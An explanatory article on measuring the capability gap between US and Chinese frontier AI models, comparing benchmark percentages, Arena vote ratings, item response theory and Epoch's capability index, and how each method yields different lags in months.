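# The measured gap between United States and Chinese frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025

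## What the gap is and the ways to state it

The United States and China produce nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. American companies have led throughout. On an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Universities, government agencies and independent analysts have tried to measure the size of the lead, and their estimates range from near parity to over a year.

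In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, declared that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. Both can be right because they measured the gap differently. Stanford compared ratings based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. CAISI compared results on a set of demanding tasks, then worked out how long ago American models had done equally well.

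### Frontier models and who makes them

A frontier model is the most capable model publicly released by a given date, in the world or in one country. The United States and China therefore each have a frontier, and the gap is the distance between them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic researchers choose to test, uses nearly the same definition. It defines "most capable" as having the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI computes a single ECI score for each model from many tests, on a scale that sets OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Release dates alone would not identify the most capable model, because Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day and their ECI scores differ appreciably.

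"Publicly released" excludes models that only a company's own staff can use. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Anthropic's employees had some version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. Outsiders rarely learn such dates, so nearly every measurement of the gap compares released products.

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Among Chinese developers, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) highlights Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). ByteDance is another main Chinese developer.

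Epoch AI observes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model has private parameters, and users reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. These definitions follow *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Because of this split, the lag of open models behind closed ones closely resembles the lag of China behind the United States. The match is imperfect. For example, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

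A model's openness also affects how testers run it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it had to query the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services.

### Gaps in points

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest way to state a gap is as the difference between two scores on one benchmark, in percentage points. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent. The estimate was based on scores from LiveBench, a public benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, or about 3 per cent when expressed as a share of the score.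 Readers will find gaps stated both ways, often without a label.

Ratings based on votes use a different kind of point. On the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and the site turns these choices into an Elo-type rating like those used in chess. On the usual Elo convention, a 400-point lead means the odds are ten to one that a voter will prefer the leader's answer, and a 40-point lead means voters prefer it about 56% of the time. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding the same number of points to every model's rating would not change the predicted votes.

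Combined indices merge many benchmarks into one score per model. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs from 0 to 100, while ECI has no upper limit. In late November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Whether this 18-point gap is large depends on how fast models' scores rise.

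Rank, which headlines often use, is a worse way to state the gap because it shows how many models are ahead but not how far ahead they are. The Korea Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July 2026 and ninth by September. Its rank fell because American companies had released several more models, not because Kimi K3 had deteriorated.

### Putting models and questions on one scale

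Raw percentages have a defect that matters a great deal for this subject: the same difference in ability produces a large gap on one test and a tiny gap on another. Item response theory (IRT) is the standard remedy. Psychologists developed it for school and aptitude tests, where examiners want to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from nothing but a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It uses the simplest version, in which each question has one parameter:

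p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model answers correctly, θ is the model's ability, and δ is the question's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that a follower has ability 0 and a leader has ability 1.1. The leader's odds are then about three times the follower's on every question, whatever its difficulty. The percentages look quite different:

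| Question | Follower (θ = 0) | Leader (θ = 1.1) | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (δ = −3) | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Middling (δ = 0) | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Hard (δ = 3) | 5% | 13% | 8 points |

An analyst would report near parity using only the easy questions, but a wide lead using only those of medium difficulty. The easy questions show little difference because they are saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

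θ and δ are not known beforehand, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. CAISI sets the scale so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task, which would put the invented follower and leader roughly 200 points apart. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, meaning that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high. Yet both models scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition problems for high-school students.

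ECI uses a closely related formula. As scaling01 explains, it estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, where the slope is how sharply scores change with ability.

Both versions simplify by assuming that a single number can sum up a model, when the gap can differ by type of task. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but was similar at cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind at cyber tasks.

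### Gaps in months

A gap stated as time is a lag. Readers who have never heard of Elo ratings can understand a lag in months, and months allow comparison between tests with different scales. There are two kinds of lag, which scaling01 separates clearly.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. Published figures are usually backward-looking, since the forward-looking lag requires a forecast about chips, talent and the pace of research. For Kimi K3, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at roughly four to five months on ECI. The forward-looking estimate was 11 months: on its fitted trend, China would match Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, only in March 2027. (The count starts at the April launch. From Kimi K3's announcement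 in mid-July, the remaining wait was under eight months.)

The two kinds of lag are the same interval once the follower has caught up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to surpass it on Epoch AI's index appeared in May 2024. The backward-looking lag in May 2024 was therefore 14 months. Someone asking in March 2023 how long China would need to pass GPT-4 would have had to guess that figure. A backward-looking lag is always somewhat out of date because it describes a capability the leader reached some time ago.

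Simple arithmetic connects months to points. If the follower is Δ points behind, the leader gains r points a year and the follower gains s points a year, then on straight trend lines:

backward-looking lag = Δ/r years, and forward-looking lag = Δ/s years.

If the gap is 8 points, the leader gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 12, the backward-looking lag is six months and the forward-looking lag is eight. If the leader had instead been gaining 32 points a year, the backward-looking lag would be only three months, although the follower would be just as many points behind. When the frontier speeds up, each month of lag represents more progress. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi makes this point when he puts the model fewer months behind than its predecessors but adds that "the months are denser now".

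Real data follow such lines only loosely, because scores jump when developers release new models. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points, which it compares to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### Dating a follower that falls between two releases

Because scores rise in jumps, a follower's score almost never equals that of an earlier American model, so the analyst must decide which date to count from. In an invented example, the leader releases model A on 1 January with a score of 140 and model B on 1 July with a score of 148. On 1 October the follower releases a model that scores 142. The follower's lag is nine months if counted from model A's release and three months if counted from model B's.

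The same scores and dates give three different lags, depending on the method. The follower is nine months behind A, the model scoring just below it, and three months behind B, the model scoring just above it. Interpolation gives a lag of seven and a half months, because the follower's score of 142 is a quarter of the way from A's 140 to B's 148, and a quarter of the way from January to July is mid-February.

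Each method measures something slightly different. Counting from Model B, as Epoch AI's procedure in effect does, gives the time since the public could first use an American model at least as good as the follower's. Counting from Model A gives the time since the release of the last American model that the follower has clearly beaten. Interpolation assumes that the leader improved steadily between January and July, which may well describe the work inside the laboratory, but customers could not have bought a model at the interpolated level in February. All three lags also grow with time, so by 1 November each is a month longer even though neither side has released anything.

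*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance on AISI's cyber tests fell between that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, so the gap was about eight months measured from GPT-5 and about five measured from Claude Opus 4.5.

For Kimi K3, scaling01 found the neighbours to be GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which were released close together. This put the lag between 4.37 and 5.29 months, and interpolation gave 5.27. The data are not precise enough to support those decimals. The lag was based on a preliminary ECI score of 155.53, with a 90% interval from 153.87 to 158.21. At the pace scaling01 estimates for OpenAI, 14.3 points a year, the width of that interval equals more than three months of progress.

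Some analysts avoid the choice of neighbour by fitting a smooth line through each country's frontier models and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. Scaling01 prefers this method, which gave a gap of 6.08 months for July 2026, outside the range that the neighbouring models allowed. Because each line is fitted to the whole history, a model that beats its own country's trend changes the estimate little at first. This is useful if the model is a fluke, but it delays the recognition of a lasting change of pace.

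### Why the size of the lead matters

Governments and companies already reason from these numbers. In an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. How much they can slow down depends on whether the lead is growing or shrinking, as well as on its size. A lead of a few months could become impossible to close if being ahead speeds up the leader's further progress, but it would give only a short head start if followers can cheaply copy what leaders have shown to work. The choice of unit can affect whether the lead appears to be growing, because a lag that stays constant in months will widen in points whenever the frontier accelerates.

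## Benchmark scores and public votes

Claims that China has nearly caught up are based mostly on gaps measured in percentage points on well-known public benchmarks or in rating points from users' votes. The most widely quoted figures come from Stanford's AI Index. Its 2025 edition compared the best American and Chinese scores on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and at the end of 2024.

### Four benchmarks over one year

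MMLU has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MMMU has college-level questions about pictures, such as charts, circuit diagrams and medical scans. MATH has problems from American high-school mathematics competitions and is scored on the final answer. HumanEval has 164 short descriptions of Python functions. The model writes code for each one, and a program tests whether the code works. The score is the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

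Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the chapter of the index that covers capabilities, gives the American lead in percentage points:

| Benchmark | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |

On HumanEval, the lead shrank from about 52 problems to six.

### How much of the fall saturation explains

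A difference of one logit, the unit of ability in item response theory, means scores of 50% and 73% on a hard test but 95% and 98% on an easy one. Both countries' models improved greatly during 2024, which made all four tests easier for them. The gaps on MATH and HumanEval would therefore have narrowed somewhat even if the Chinese models had remained just as far behind in ability.

A rough calculation suggests that this explanation accounts for only part of the narrowing. For a given gap in points, the difference in ability is smallest when the two scores are equally far above and below 50%, so a 17.5-point gap on MMLU implies a difference of at least 0.71 logits (58.75% against 41.25%). For that difference to appear as only 0.3 points a year later, the American leader would have had to score about 99.7%, but the best models of late 2024 scored around 90%.

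The table below repeats the exercise for all four tests. The assumed American scores are round figures close to the best models' scores at the time.

| Benchmark | Smallest possible ability gap, end of 2023 | American score needed for saturation alone to explain the fall | Assumed American score, end of 2024 | Ability gap at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.71 logits | 99.7% | 90% | 0.03 logits |
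| MMMU | 0.54 logits | 85.5% | 78% | 0.42 logits |
| MATH | 0.99 logits | 99.0% | 95% | 0.29 logits |
| HumanEval | 1.31 logits | 98.6% | 95% | 0.59 logits |

The calculation treats all the questions on a test as equally hard, so the second decimals mean little. Still, saturation cannot explain the whole fall in the gap on any of the four tests, and it explains almost none of the fall on MMLU. Its effect is largest on HumanEval, where the gap in scores shrank by 88% but the gap in ability may have shrunk by little more than half. Chinese models gained ground in 2024, though the raw percentages overstate the gain.

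MMMU is the exception among the four benchmarks, with a gap that fell by 40% in points and by perhaps a quarter in ability. Part of the reason is that MMMU was further from its ceiling. Stanford HAI lists MMLU and HumanEval among the saturated tests, and MMMU among the newer and more challenging ones. MMMU also requires a model to interpret images, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the Chinese models that attracted most attention that winter, handled only text. MMMU dates from late 2023, so its questions had also had less time to enter training data. Four pairs of numbers are not enough to show which of these reasons mattered most. If it was the distance from the ceiling, MMMU is the best of the four benchmarks for judging the overall gap. If it was the images, MMMU mainly shows that Chinese developers were behind on image interpretation.

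Score gaps also shrink near zero, so a harder test does not always separate models better. Stanford HAI reported that AI systems solved only 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. A model one logit stronger would have scored about 5%, only three points more. A benchmark separates the leading models well only while their scores are near the middle of its range, a period that used to last a few years and lately lasts months.

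### Faulty questions, leaked questions and companies' own scores

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the next year's edition of the same chapter, shows how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options instead of four. Stanford HAI also notes that MMLU scores shift by around 4% to 5% with the wording of the prompt. That is more than ten times the 0.3-point American lead of late 2024, so it is uncertain which country was ahead.

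MMLU-Pro has since become saturated too. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored between 87% and just over 91%. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, ranked above the company's later GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which suggests the benchmark is now of little use for measuring a gap between countries.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. If the official answer is wrong, a model that knows the subject loses the mark, so the best models bunch together below 100%. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid-question rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. However, the chart that shows these rates labels its axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be bad. If that is what the review measured, far fewer than 42% of all GSM8K questions are faulty.

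Contamination can have the opposite effect. A model whose training data included the test questions can score well by remembering the answers. MMLU, MATH and HumanEval had all been public since 2021 or earlier, so any developer, American or Chinese, could have trained on them by accident or on purpose. Only tests with unpublished questions rule this out. Contamination narrows the apparent gap if the trailing model's training data contained more of the questions than the leading model's did, or if the leading model was already near the maximum score and had little to gain.

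Many of the scores also come from the companies that built the models. The AI Index collects them from leaderboards, papers and product announcements, and assumes that company-reported results are accurate. The same chapter says that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than the developers reported. Companies also prompt their models in different ways. A difference of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of a real gap, though none of this shows that Chinese scores were more inflated than American ones.

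### How votes become a rating

Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, escapes some of these problems. It has no fixed list of questions to leak, because users type in new prompts every day, and no maximum score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site turns votes into scores. Each model m has an unknown strength β(m), and the probability that the model shown on the left wins a vote is

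P(left wins) = σ(β(left) − β(right))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the formula of item response theory with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. A computer searches for the strengths under which users' votes are most probable. On the Elo scale, one unit of strength equals about 174 rating points.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each win rate equals odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 70-point lead. A is therefore 140 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win about 69% of votes against C, even if voters had never compared the two. That prediction depends on strength being transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C.

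The conversion from points to win rates gives the best sense of how large a gap is. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), leaving ties aside. Here is the American lead in the two editions of the AI Index:

| Month | Edition | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | | | 103 | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 53% |
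| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

The 103-point figure comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart based on the 2025 edition. Even in January 2024, the best Chinese model would have won more than a third of the votes against the best American one.

### Two values for the same month

The two editions differ on February 2025, most likely because they used different versions of the score. The 2026 edition states that it uses leaderboard data with style control switched on. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced this option in August 2024, when many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Voters were suspected of rewarding long, nicely formatted answers.

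Style control adds terms to the fit for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates how much each feature sways voters, and the models' estimated strengths account for the rest. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They also warn that the correction may go too far. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes an answer both longer and better, and the fit cannot separate how much of its appeal is due to length.

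The 2025 edition almost certainly used the score without style control. A spring 2025 leaderboard snapshot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the main Arena score and the style-controlled rank in separate columns, so the main score did not yet include style control.

Switching versions changed the American leader as well as the size of the lead. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) lists Google at 1,385, OpenAI at 1,366 and DeepSeek at 1,362. The 23-point gap was Google's lead over DeepSeek, while OpenAI led DeepSeek by only four points. For the same month, the 2026 edition lists OpenAI's o1 as the American leader, five points above DeepSeek-R1, released in January. Google's best model probably owed part of its rating to style.

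Changes in how Arena processes votes may also have contributed. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena strengthened its filter against repeated prompts in July 2025, and the filter then removed around 10% of votes. That month Arena also improved the weighting that keeps frequently shown models from counting too much. If Arena recomputed earlier months, these changes would have shifted the February 2025 scores too.

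A five-point lead is hard to distinguish from a tie. In the spring 2025 snapshot, the score for a preview of xAI's Grok 3 had a margin of error of five or six points either way, even with nearly 10,000 votes.

Comparisons are safest within a single edition. In the 2025 edition, the US lead fell from 103 points to 23. The 2026 edition declared the gap "effectively closed", although it showed the lead rising from 5 points to 39 over a year. Both leads are small, and Stanford HAI describes the movement as fluctuation. That is a fair reading because a single release can move the lead by dozens of points, but a small, fluctuating lead still means the gap has not closed.

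### Why "2.7%" means little

Stanford HAI also states the 39-point lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. This percentage means almost nothing, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would rise to 8.4%, though the gap would still be 39 points.

Journalists repeat such percentages. Scientific American reported that the top-ranked model on Arena had scored about 12% higher than the tenth-ranked one in early 2024, but only 5% in early 2025. The narrowing was real, but a reader could easily think the tenth-ranked model was 5% less capable. The American lead of March 2026 could have been reported just as briefly, and more informatively, as "wins 56 votes in 100."

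The win rate depends on what people ask. If two models both answer a simple question well, the votes will split almost evenly, even if one is much better at hard problems. In November 2025, Arena launched a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of the total, and reported that these prompts separated the models more sharply. A model that wins 56% of votes on everyday prompts may therefore have a much larger lead on difficult work. Voters can also prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

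### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Arena's rankings favour a few large companies. They examined about two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

Their main charge concerns unreleased models. Arena let companies test several versions anonymously and did not require them to publish every score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release in 2025 and ten from Google between January and March. A company that tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score will, on average, get a score above that of a typical version. In their simulation, testing 20 versions added about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper puts the gain at about 100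 points for only ten versions, which does not fit.)

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test of multiple submissions on the live Chatbot Arena site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

A second charge is that some companies get much more Arena data than others. Companies receive the prompts that users send to their models, so those whose models appear more often collect more. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test whether the data help, they trained a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from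 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The benefit on other kinds of tasks was limited.

Arena rejected most of this criticism. It replied that any company may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It said that the simulated gain came from a spread between versions that the critics had chosen themselves, and that the scores of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. It also argued that the training result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Arena calculated that the benefit of testing 50 versions was around 11 points after 3,000 votes and shrank to zero as new votes came in.

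The figures of 11 and 50 describe different effects. Arena's figure of 11 points covers luck alone. In the spring 2025 snapshot, the margin of error at 10,000 votes implies a standard error of about five points at 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would then score about 11 points too high on average, which matches Arena's figure. New votes do remove this error.

Choosing the best of 20 versions would gain 50 points only if the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce at that number of votes. Voters would have to like some versions more than others. The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B candidates makes such a spread conceivable, but one pair with wide margins of error is weak evidence. New votes would not remove this advantage, because voters really do prefer the chosen version. Arena considers that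 a good thing, since it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, which means tuning a model to one site's voters without making it better in general.

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. Since September 2025, it has also labelled the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response had skipped over the point he found most interesting, that companies could publish only their best result.

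If the criticism is right, Arena has probably overstated the American lead. Singh and colleagues name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries of private testing. They also found that Arena removed open-weight models more often than closed ones, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. A bias of 10 to 50 points would be as large as the American lead, which was between 5 and 39 points in 2025 and early 2026. But the paper does not estimate the effect on the gap between the two countries, and Chinese companies may also have tuned their models to voters' tastes.

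### LiveBench in 2026

The latest measure of this kind comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the American lead averaged 10% to 15% over the 12 months before the summer of 2026. The lead was 9% in May and 6% in June, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out. It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Mint and others reported in early October.

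Unlike an Arena score, a LiveBench score has a true zero, so the gap between two models can meaningfully be expressed as a percentage. The percentage depends on whether one compares marks gained or marks lost. DeepSeek scored 3% lower than the American leader but lost 14% more marks (18.9 against 16.6). As both scores approach the maximum, the percentage gap in marks gained shrinks towards zero, but the percentage gap in marks lost may not shrink.

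The LiveBench series follows only one model per country, so each drop in the gap reflects a single release, and the next American release could reverse it. The series also doesn't show how few strong Chinese models there were. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. In late November, the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index was 18 points, or 28% of the leader's score. New American models may explain some of the increase from October's 3%, but using a different test can also make the measured gap much larger.

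## Months behind on combined capability indices

A combined index draws on many benchmarks, so analysts can use it to track frontier models for longer than any single test allows and to express the gap between two models in months. The best-known estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and they can differ sharply. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind American models on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI.

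### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each benchmark a slope k as well as a difficulty δ. The expected score of a model with ability θ is

expected score = σ(k(θ − δ))

Two hypothetical benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140, but one has a slope of 0.2 and the other a slope of 0.05. On the steeper benchmark, a model with an ability of 145 should score 73%, and one with an ability of 150 should score 88%. On the other, the same two models should score 56% and 62%. The steeper benchmark therefore better distinguishes models of similar ability.

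The fit does not require every model to be run on every benchmark. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between were run on some of the old benchmarks and some of the new ones, and these overlaps allow all the models to be placed on one scale.

The scores alone don't determine the units, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

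Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models. From September 2024 it rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-point gain took about two months at the slower pace and takes less than four weeks at the faster one.

Published scores also change, because every new test result alters the fit. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 in the edition that Epoch AI used to compare the two countries, and 146.5 in the edition of 1 September 2026. That revision equals more than a month and a half of progress at the current pace, so a comparison should take all its scores from one edition.

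### Seven months on average

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that every frontier model was American. That finding depends on counting Google DeepMind as American, because its models led the index more than once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

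To measure the lag, Epoch AI first lists the models that had their country's highest ECI score when they came out. It then drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because the data begin only in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that score. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

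The table below applies these rules to Epoch AI's scores. It gives two counts because the rules leave some doubt about which American release to count from. An American model is "ahead" of a Chinese one if it scored more than one point higher; otherwise, the Chinese model has "matched" it.

| Date | Best Chinese model | ECI | Months since the last American model it matched | Months since the first American model ahead of it |
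|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | 13.8 (GPT-4) | 2.2 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | 4.3 (o1-mini) | 1.1 (o1) |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 141.8 | 5.3 (o1) | 2.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 145.3 | 4.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3.3 (o3) |
| 31 December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 9.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5 (o3) |

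Two other Chinese record-setters, Qwen2.5-72B of September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024, are missing because their lags are unclear when a model and its update share a score. This edition gives one score to the May and September 2024 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one to the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3. The September 2026 edition scores each version separately, with the later Gemini more than five points above the earlier one and the later DeepSeek-V3 about four points above the original.

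The 14-month maximum is the least reliable number in the series. Epoch AI says a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, but that model, DeepSeek-V2, scored 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8. It counts as having caught up only because of the one-point rule. Under a strict rule, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 would be Qwen2.5-72B, on 19 September 2024, and the lag would be 18 months.

DeepSeek-V2's lag is only two months, rather than 14, when counted from the first American model that outscored it. The two figures differ so much because the frontier had barely moved. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released almost a year after GPT-4, scored less than one point higher. When the frontier is that flat, a trivial difference in score can move the starting date by a year, so a lag in months is a poor measure of how far behind the follower is.

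Read literally, Epoch AI's wording measures the lag from the date an American model moves ahead. By that measure, the lag would have fallen to about one month when R1 was released, but Epoch AI reports a minimum of four. Four months fits a lag measured from the release of the last American model that a Chinese model had matched. Calculated daily, however, that lag would have kept growing after May 2024 and reached 18 months in September, above the reported maximum. The published minimum and maximum look more like lags on the days Chinese models were released than the extremes of a daily series.

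The mean gap is more reliable. Averaged daily over the whole period, it is roughly six months when counted from the first American model ahead of the best Chinese model, and a little over eight when counted from the last American model that a Chinese model had matched. Seven months is a fair summary, though it covers very different conditions and is raised by the months before DeepSeek-V2 and R1.

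### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

R1 prompted much of the talk of China catching up, and on the ECI it came closer to the US frontier than any earlier Chinese model. It scored 139.33, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.44, released on 12 September 2024) and the full o1 (142.28, released on 17 December 2024). R1 was released on 20 January 2025, so its lag is 4.3 months (130 days) counted from o1-mini, or 1.1 months (34 days) counted from o1.

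Interpolating between o1-mini and o1 gives an intermediate lag of 2.7 months. R1 scored 2.89 points above o1-mini, and o1 scored 5.84 points above o1-mini, so R1 had covered 49% of the distance between the two American models. They were released 96 days apart, and 49% of that is 47 or 48 days, which puts the matching date at the end of October. The lag runs from then to R1's release on 20 January.

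The September 2026 edition also gives 2.7 months, although it raises all three scores by a few tenths of a point. Combining the older score for R1 with the newer scores for the OpenAI models gives 2.9 months. This error is small only because the revisions to these models' scores were small.

Uncertainty in the scores matters more. Epoch AI gives R1 an interval from 136.87 to 141.20, which is almost four months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. With the two American scores held fixed, the interpolated lag is 4.0 months at the bottom of R1's interval and 1.7 months at the top. The American scores are uncertain too, and their intervals both overlap R1's, so R1 could have been level with either o1-mini or o1 on this index.

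The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Epoch AI's table dates o1 to 5 December 2024 but the version it tested to 17 December. Counting from the earlier date lengthens the lag by 12 days, to 1.5 months.

R1 was most likely two to four months behind the American frontier when it came out. Epoch AI's minimum of four months is at the high end of that range.

### Whether the lag had reopened by the end of 2025

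After R1, Chinese developers kept setting national records, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking brought the lag back to three or four months in July 2025. In the edition Epoch AI used, progress then nearly stopped for the rest of the year. Qwen3-Max set a new Chinese record in September by 0.02 points, but its uncertainty interval was more than 13 points wide. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, which followed in November and December, scored slightly lower.

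According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. On 31 December, o3 was eight and a half months old. The lag had therefore widened again since January, from 1.1 months to 8.5 by one measure and from 4.3 to 9.2 by the other.

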